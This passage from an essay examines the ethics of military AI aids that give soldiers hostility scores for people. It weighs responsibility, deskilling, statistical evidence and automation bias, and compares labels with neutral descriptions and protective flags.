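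Making a first judgement does not guarantee independence either. Holbrook's participants also answered before they heard from the robot, and they still changed their answers to match it in most disagreements. They could not look at the photograph again, but a soldier with a drone overhead can look again. When the soldier disagrees with the aid, the tablet could therefore reopen the video at the moment that most affected the score, instead of only asking whether he wants to change his answer.

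Recording first judgements would also let the army compare each soldier's estimates before and after he saw the score, and so measure how often the score changed his mind. In exercises, the army could also measure how often the change was for the better.

A pause alone is less promising. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, more time did not make people less likely to follow wrong answers. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment came before the suggestion, when participants had only the picture to think about. If a tablet displayed "59 percent hostile" and then blocked the strike option for 30 seconds, the soldier would see the estimate before the wait began.

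In the original scenario, the platoon has at least six minutes, so there is time to withhold the score for 30 seconds while the soldier studies the video. If the men were already aiming rifles at the platoon, the same delay could lead to deaths, and the soldier would need a way to skip it. Designers would then have to accept that some frightened soldiers would skip it even when there was still time to look.

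## The ethical case against labelling people

French's objection is about who judges a person to be hostile, so it would remain even if an experiment showed that labels don't make soldiers less accurate. She contrasts information "from which soldiers make their own determination" with a system that "actually labels those persons", even with the "hedge" of a percentage. Her objection covers labels of safety as well as hostility, since she mentions people marked "as hostile or not a threat".

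French draws this distinction in one sentence and does not explain why it matters ethically. She then asks whether the rule of distinction can become "a numbers game". Her chapter and the writers she quotes suggest that the distinction may matter because a label can obscure who is responsible for the judgement, hide the reasons for it, or deprive soldiers of practice in judging. Philosophers of law offer another reason, which French does not discuss. They doubt that statistics about a group can justify a verdict on one of its members.

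### Who answers for the judgement

In *Technology and moral vacuums in just war theorising*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2018) argues that undue deference to technology reduces combatants and civilians to data points. French quotes her account of a "moral vacuum", which opens "when certain parameters of harm are no one's responsibility" because technology has determined that the harm is permissible. Schwarz's example is the signature strike, an attack on someone whose pattern of behaviour resembles a terrorist's. She asks who is responsible for the death if an algorithm found the resemblance and nobody can easily verify it.

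French uses this passage to argue against fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. On the trail, a soldier still has to ask for the strike, so there is somebody to hold responsible. Similarly, French and Lindsay attribute the misidentification to the Vincennes's computer, but think responsibility can reasonably rest with the crew members who authorised the launch.

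Accountability could still be lost at an earlier step. Suppose the three men turn out to have been farmers. The soldier says he relied on the score, and the officer says he assumed the soldier had watched the video. The engineers say they only estimated a probability and never told anyone to shoot. All of them may be telling the truth. French and Lindsay fear that investigators in such a case could choose between the manufacturer, the programmers and the technician, and end up holding nobody accountable.

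*The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an article on the Blog of the APA, an American philosophers' website, replies that machines can only malfunction, not commit war crimes, and that responsibility belongs to the whole system, including its people. This is true, but it doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility. An army could make a rule that one named officer is answerable for the definition of "hostile", another for testing the program in the district, and a third for the strike. Such a rule would leave much less doubt about who is responsible, without removing the label.

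It would not ensure that anyone had judged these particular men. The officer who approved the definition has never seen them, and the soldier who sees them may have accepted the program's conclusion. With French's preferred display, the soldier has to reach his own conclusion. A label is compatible with responsibility only if he treats it as evidence and still decides for himself.

Leaving the judgement to a system may not relieve a soldier's conscience either. French discusses a proposal for AI to help medics decide which casualties to treat first. This might spare them some guilt, but French shares the doubts of Sara Gaines, whose student paper she cites, because medics who disagreed with the system could still wonder whether they should have overruled it. A soldier who struck because of a score could wonder the same.

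Schwarz goes much further in a later essay, *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), writing that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" from armed forces that rely on AI. The soldier's case supports only the narrower worry that each person involved will leave the judgement to somebody else.

### Reasons a soldier can check

If the tablet reports that one man is carrying a long object, the soldier can look at the video and see that it is a hoe. If it shows only "59 percent hostile", he can form his own opinion of the men, but he can't find the mistake in the program's estimate, so he has to accept or reject the whole estimate.

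French reports good evidence for this argument, though she does not make it in these terms. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning judged the faulty program. Too many of them trusted it, she writes, until they learned which patterns it used. They needed to know the reasons behind its classifications because their general technical knowledge had not been enough.

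French has also told the story of Michael Campbell, a US Marine colonel in Somalia in 1992. His superiors ordered him to destroy three tanks on the edge of a poor village. As his unit approached, the turrets turned towards it, and his men urgently asked to fire first. He hesitated, possibly because the turrets were moving oddly. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. They had been playing in tanks that the enemy had abandoned overnight.

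French asks how much more pressure Campbell would have felt if an AI system had marked the tanks as urgent targets. The label "enemy tank" would have been correct, but it would not have shown him who was inside. The story is limited, though, because people retell it for the lives his hesitation saved, and a commander who hesitated in front of a manned tank might not have survived to describe it.

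An accurate label for a person can also leave out what matters most. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) recounts an episode from *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of about five or six walked towards his sniper team with some goats. She was scouting for Taliban fighters. Scharre believes that the laws of war made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. A program could have rated her 95 percent likely to be a target and been right, but the description "a small girl with goats" would have been far more useful to the soldiers.

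#### Descriptions select too

Somebody has to decide what a description includes. The phrase "three adult men" leaves out how old the men are, whether they are laughing and what they have in their bags. French describes what to tell a computer to look for as a value-laden question, and quotes the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's view that choices about data are "fundamentally moral". It is therefore hard to argue that a description leaves the whole judgement to the soldier.

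A selective description can mislead as badly as a label. Suppose 20 percent of the groups in a valley are hostile, and a drone observes five independent signs in one of them. Three of the signs are twice as common among hostile groups as among harmless ones, and the other two are twice as common among harmless groups. Given all five signs, the chance that the group is hostile is 33 percent. If the aid reports only the three incriminating signs, a soldier who reasons perfectly will conclude that the chance is 67 percent.

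French could reply that the soldier can check each reported sign and look for others. This is an advantage only if he does look, and people often miss what an aid does not report. Designers would have to include signs of peaceful activity in the description, and French gives no rule for choosing them.

#### A description can hide doubt

The description "one man carrying a rifle" sounds like a fact even when the identification is uncertain. Suppose the program gives a 60 percent chance that the object is a rifle, and that in this district 90 percent of men with rifles and 20 percent of men without them are hostile. The chance that this man is hostile is then 0.6 × 90 plus 0.4 × 20, or 62 percent. A soldier who reads only "carrying a rifle" would put it at 90 percent, so in this case the hostility score is less misleading.

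Designers could write "long object, 60 percent likely to be a rifle" instead. French could accept this, because she objects to attaching a percentage to a verdict about a person, not to percentages in general. But the soldier would then have to calculate for himself what the description implies about the person, and people do such calculations badly without teaching. Soldiers given these descriptions would therefore need the statistical training that Eichler and Thompson proposed, perhaps even more than soldiers given a score.

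### When a human scout says "hostile"

Soldiers have always labelled people for each other. A scout who radios "they look hostile" is passing on a judgement, and it would be absurd to forbid that. If a program does the same thing using sensors better than human eyesight, critics need to explain why that is worse.

Humans do mislabel people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a night-and-day firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. His Ranger platoon had been fighting for 20 hours when intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. French and Lindsay themselves cite an experiment by the psychologist Joshua Correll in which participants had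 to decide quickly whether to shoot figures in a video game. Participants mistook unarmed Black men for armed ones more often than they did unarmed white men.

One difference is that a soldier can question a scout. Ramos could have asked his snipers whether they had seen weapons, faces or only movement. A scout also shares responsibility for his report and may choose his words more carefully if he expects questions. Ramos told his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it, but the snipers could still have explained their part in it.

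These differences are matters of degree. A program could list the signs that raised its score, while a tired sniper may be unable to say why some figures looked wrong. Several human reports can also rest on one mistake. Ramos's snipers and gunners may both have seen enemies because everybody had been told to expect them, in which case their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

However, a program's mistakes can spread further. A scout prejudiced against men in black turbans endangers the people near his platoon, while a program with the same prejudice endangers people wherever the army uses it. Scouts also differ from each other, so a second scout may catch the mistake. This is a good reason to test programs more strictly than scouts, but it doesn't show that labelling is wrong in itself. The objection is stronger when nobody can question a label, even one assigned by an officer.

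### Losing practice in judging

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) warns of moral deskilling, the loss of moral abilities that people no longer need to use. She builds on Aristotle's view that people learn to act well through repeated practice. An officer fit to overrule a decision must have made many like it and learned from the results. Vallor asks where the next generation of supervisors will get this practice if software takes over these decisions.

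Vallor thinks losing the ability to act well in war matters even if civilians suffer no additional harm. She says most people would regret it if nobody could make beautiful and useful objects by hand, even if machines made them all. She considers the ability to act well in war much more valuable than handicraft.

Her main examples are weapons that leave a human supervisor only a fraction of a second to intervene. But she also discusses software that merely selects targets, such as a West Point algorithm for ranking members of a terrorist network. A hostility score automates less of the work, since the soldier still decides whether to ask for a strike, but he gets less practice in telling fighters from farmers.

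French and Lindsay share this concern. They expect that a soldier who has not made such decisions in a long time will be slow to notice when software starts behaving unethically. They compare this with the US Naval Academy, which stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars and later reinstated the course. The fleet wanted a backup for satellite navigation and a way to notice its errors.

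The comparison suggests an easy remedy. The Navy kept its satellite receivers, and an army could likewise keep the scores but make soldiers practise without them. Vallor doubts that simulations are serious enough to build virtue. But no army can give its soldiers real decisions about killing for practice, so armies have always had to build it mostly through exercises.

Hovd disputes the premise of Vallor's argument. If soldiers could acquire military virtue only through war, he argues, most would never see enough combat to acquire it, and elected politicians would have no basis for judging what their armies do. He uses one of her examples, Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who landed between American troops and fleeing civilians at My Lai in 1968 to try to stop the massacre of villagers. Hovd points out that Thompson had grown up in a disciplined family that condemned racism and had been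 active in his church and the Boy Scouts, so he had brought much of his moral judgement with him to Vietnam.

This is a good reply to the fear that soldiers will forget why killing farmers is wrong. It is less convincing about labels, because a religious upbringing doesn't teach a soldier to recognise a farmer in an Afghan valley. Hovd accepts that soldiers in new situations may need new practical skills. A label seems more likely to weaken these skills than to weaken a soldier's conscience, but a conscientious soldier may still kill farmers if he mistakes them for fighters.

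Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from changes in what military institutions can do than from changes in individual character. An army that trusted its scores could, for example, stop sending people to talk to villagers, and then even its most conscientious soldiers would know less about the men on the trail.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that officers who repeatedly defer to opaque recommendations lose practical wisdom, even if the recommendations are more accurate than their own judgement. They add that officers who routinely ignore useful tools may lack prudence. Like Vallor, they infer the loss of practical wisdom from Aristotle and do not measure it in soldiers.

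Vallor herself says that whether a technology causes deskilling depends on how people use it and has to be investigated. In a later paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she adds that technology could also improve moral skills. An army could find out whether the aid causes deskilling by testing soldiers without it before and after a year of use. If the soldier had to enter his own judgement before the tablet displayed the score, he would keep practising, and he could learn from cases in which someone later established who the people were.

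### Killing on a statistical profile

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) begins with a well-known puzzle in the philosophy of law about a bus that causes an accident. In one version, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, and courts accept this kind of evidence. In the other version, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in town. Courts are reluctant to hold the company liable in this version, even though the probability is the same.

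Judith Jarvis Thomson's answer, proposed in 1986, was that a verdict needs individualised evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. The witness says the bus was blue because she saw a blue bus, whereas the company's share of the traffic has no such connection to this accident.

Enoch and colleagues use a different test, which they call sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the conclusion been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70 percent of the buses. In *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, Enoch and Fisher argue that statistical evidence is inferior for this reason, even when both kinds of evidence make the conclusion equally probable.

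These writers discuss courts, but their test also applies to the men on the trail. The test is whether the score would have been lower if the men were farmers. Their sex and age would have been the same, and so would their location if farmers and fighters both use the road. But if the drone had filmed them burying a bomb, their activity might have been different had they been farmers.

Two groups can therefore have the same score for different reasons. On one road, 59 percent of all groups are hostile, and the program gives every group there a score of 59. In a quiet valley, only 5 percent of groups are hostile, but the drone observes a group showing behaviour that occurs in 82 percent of hostile groups and 3 percent of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, that group also has a 59 percent chance of being hostile.

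If soldiers struck every group with this score, about 41 of 100 strikes would hit harmless people in either place. But on the road they would strike every harmless group they observed, whatever it did, while in the valley they would spare 97 percent of harmless groups. Villagers on the road would therefore have grounds to object that behaving peacefully could not have protected them, which the score alone does not reveal.

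Enoch and colleagues similarly argue that punishment by courts encourages people to obey the law only if obeying it changes the evidence against them. A fighter who laid down his rifle and went home along this road would be in as much danger as before.

Michael Pardo prefers a test of safety, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their own test against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. A strike on the road would fail both tests, because 41 percent of the groups there are harmless and the program cannot tell them apart from the others.

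#### Does war need individual evidence?

Soldiers may attack enemy soldiers because they belong to an army, without knowing what any of them has done. But they still need individual evidence, as a court would, that the man they are attacking belongs to the enemy. A uniform is suitable evidence, unlike being an adult man on a road, because he wears it as a member of the army and would probably wear something else if he were a farmer.

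Enoch and his colleagues are also cautious about what their account can justify. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper from the same group, criticises "knowledge-fetishism", the tendency to value knowledge in the law for its own sake. If a statistical method led to fewer wrongful deaths in war, an army that rejected it because it lacked sensitivity would be letting people die in order to have better grounds for its beliefs.

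The argument also does not distinguish labels from descriptions. A soldier who shot the men because a display described them as "three adult men on the road" would have no better evidence than the program. But a high score based on a filmed ambush would be sensitive. The puzzle therefore supports telling soldiers which signs produced a score, and refusing a strike unless at least one of those signs would probably have been absent if the men were harmless.

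### If labels saved lives

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that fear and rage lead people in combat to break the laws of war, and that robots could follow those laws better. He makes this argument to defend autonomous weapons, but a more modest version applies to labels. If soldiers killed fewer innocent people when given labels rather than descriptions, withholding the labels would lead to more innocent deaths. Vallor accepts that a reduction in civilian deaths would have to count in favour of a technology, but she denies that it is all that matters.

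French answers that Arkin compares real, imperfect soldiers with theoretical robots, and that war crimes are the exception in disciplined units. This is a fair reply to a prediction, but it would not be enough if an army had carefully tested labels and found that they reduced wrongful deaths.

Her more important answer is that the kind of error matters as well as the number. She imagines an AI system for treating casualties that makes fewer mistakes than medics do, but consistently underestimates the chances of patients of one race or gender. She thinks using it would be unethical. How widely this argument applies depends on figures she doesn't give. The table shows invented numbers of wrongful deaths over the same set of patrols.

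| Display | Herders | Farmers | Traders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Aid A, with labels | 16 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Aid B, with labels | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

With both aids, herders make up 80 percent of the dead. Aid A saves ten lives in total, but six more herders die than before. Herders have a strong complaint, because the army has made other people safer at their expense. Deaths under Aid B are just as uneven, but it makes everyone safer. An army that withheld it for that reason would kill two more herders and 18 more other people. French's argument works against Aid A but is much weaker against Aid B. The army might try hiding Aid A's labels for herders before giving it up.

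French also worries about errors that no reasonable person would make. Her child's summer camp used facial recognition to find photographs for parents. From one large set, it selected six for her, and four were right. Of the other two, one showed only trees and objects, and the other showed a child who looked nothing like hers. She herself found 61 pictures of her child.

It makes no difference to someone killed in a strike whether a person would have made the same mistake, but it can matter beforehand, because people can guard against mistakes they can foresee. A farmer knows that he should not carry a rifle towards a patrol, but he has no way of knowing that a program associates his type of coat with fighters.

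The critics do not say how many wrongful deaths they would accept to preserve responsibility or moral skill. They would need to if an experiment showed that labels save lives, but none has done so yet.

### A soldier who never misreads a number

If statistical training worked perfectly, the soldier would know what a score of 59 percent means, correct it for the base rate and give it the weight it deserves. He would neither treat the men as certainly hostile nor dismiss the score, so both dangers that Eichler and Thompson described would disappear.

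He would still need to know what the program based its estimate on. If he sees a weapon on the video, he should raise the 59 percent only if the program has not already counted the weapon. His statistical training would lead him to ask whether it has, but could not give him the answer. With the statistical profile, too, he would understand the difference between the road and the valley but could not tell from the number which had produced it.

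Statistical training would make a soldier more clearly responsible for a strike, since he could not claim to have misunderstood the odds. It would not let him control how engineers defined "hostile" or tested the program, and it would not give him practice in telling fighters from farmers. He might become very good at interpreting scores and spend less time looking at people.

Perfect training weakens French's distinction in one respect. A perfectly trained soldier would treat "59 percent hostile" as a report of what a program had concluded, weigh it against everything else he knew, and then make his own determination, as she wants. Her distinction matters more for ordinary soldiers, who may find it hard to put a verdict aside once they have seen it.

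A number can also narrow the questions people ask. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) makes this argument about leaders deciding whether to go to war. He fears that AI will lead them to focus more on calculating their chances of success and less on asking what success would mean. A soldier might similarly work out the odds correctly but never ask whether the platoon could avoid the men by taking another path.

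### The option generator

French and Lindsay propose that military AI should act as an "option generator". It would process information quickly, describe the situation neutrally, and offer several courses of action with their advantages and disadvantages. They would program it never to offer only one, because a single option would sound like an order. It could also remind troops of the rules of engagement, but people would have to interpret them.

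One of French and Lindsay's examples is Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005 after a bomb killed one of their comrades. Researchers who studied one minute of the incident concluded that the Marines had missed several visual clues, such as a car riding too high to be full of explosives. French and Lindsay suggest that an AI system could have reported an apparent civilian car without a heavy load. It might also have reported likely civilians and no incoming fire, and displayed the Marines' rule against shooting unless someone shot at them.

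"Likely civilians" is a hedged label, just like "59 percent hostile", and the reminder makes clear what the Marines should do, so these messages are not neutral descriptions. They might well have saved lives, but they show how hard it is to write a useful warning without classifying anyone.

Requiring the aid to offer several options does not solve the problem either. The tablet in Eichler and Thompson's scenario already offers three while displaying a hostility score, and a list of three ways to strike would also meet the requirement. Designers would have to guarantee that the list always included waiting, taking cover or looking again, and even then the order of the options could influence a frightened soldier.

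French and Lindsay compare the system's role to that of a dissenter in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where people were more likely to defy a harmful authority when somebody else openly questioned it. A message on a screen may not have the same effect as a dissenting colleague. If soldiers obey the message without thinking, they show the same automation bias that French and Lindsay want to prevent, although the results may be better.

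### Aids that protect civilians

French would like a system that nudges soldiers towards assuming that a person is a noncombatant. This conflicts with her objection to labels that mark someone as "not a threat". She could defend an exception for protective labels, because a wrong protective label usually delays an attack, while a wrong hostile label can get an innocent person killed. The legal presumption of civilian status also supports this exception. But she would have to give up the principle that only the soldier should classify people, and a wrong protective label could also get members of the platoon killed.

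She doesn't describe how the nudge would work. If engineers lowered every score, a score of 59 might appear as 40, and the scores would no longer be calibrated. Soldiers who found out would mentally raise them again. Keeping the scores accurate and requiring more evidence before a strike would be better. Enemies would also try to exploit the system by imitating whatever it treated as peaceful, as French expects them to do with any new technology.

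A narrower design would flag particular people, such as children, the wounded, medical staff or anyone trying to surrender. This fits Vallor's suggestion that AI should inform soldiers about morally important features of the battlefield rather than replace their decisions. Some of these flags describe things a soldier can check, such as a red cross on a vehicle or raised hands. Others, such as "medic", again depend on a program's conclusion about who somebody is.

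The main weakness of protective flags is that they make everyone without one look more suspicious. Suppose 200 of 1,000 groups are hostile, and an aid marks 80 percent of harmless groups and 10 percent of hostile ones as "likely civilians". Only 20 of the 660 flagged groups are hostile (3 percent), compared with 180 of the 340 unflagged groups (53 percent). A missing flag therefore works as a hostility score, raising the probability that a group is hostile from 20 to 53 percent. This puts the 160 harmless groups that the aid failed to recognise in more danger than before.

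Ramos suggests an AI system that would compare reports from different sensors and flag contradictions, without classifying people. He thinks it might have changed the outcome in 2009. On the trail, it could alert the soldier when one sensor shows a rifle and another shows a hoe. It could not help when every sensor was wrong in the same way, and soldiers might take the absence of a flag as confirmation.
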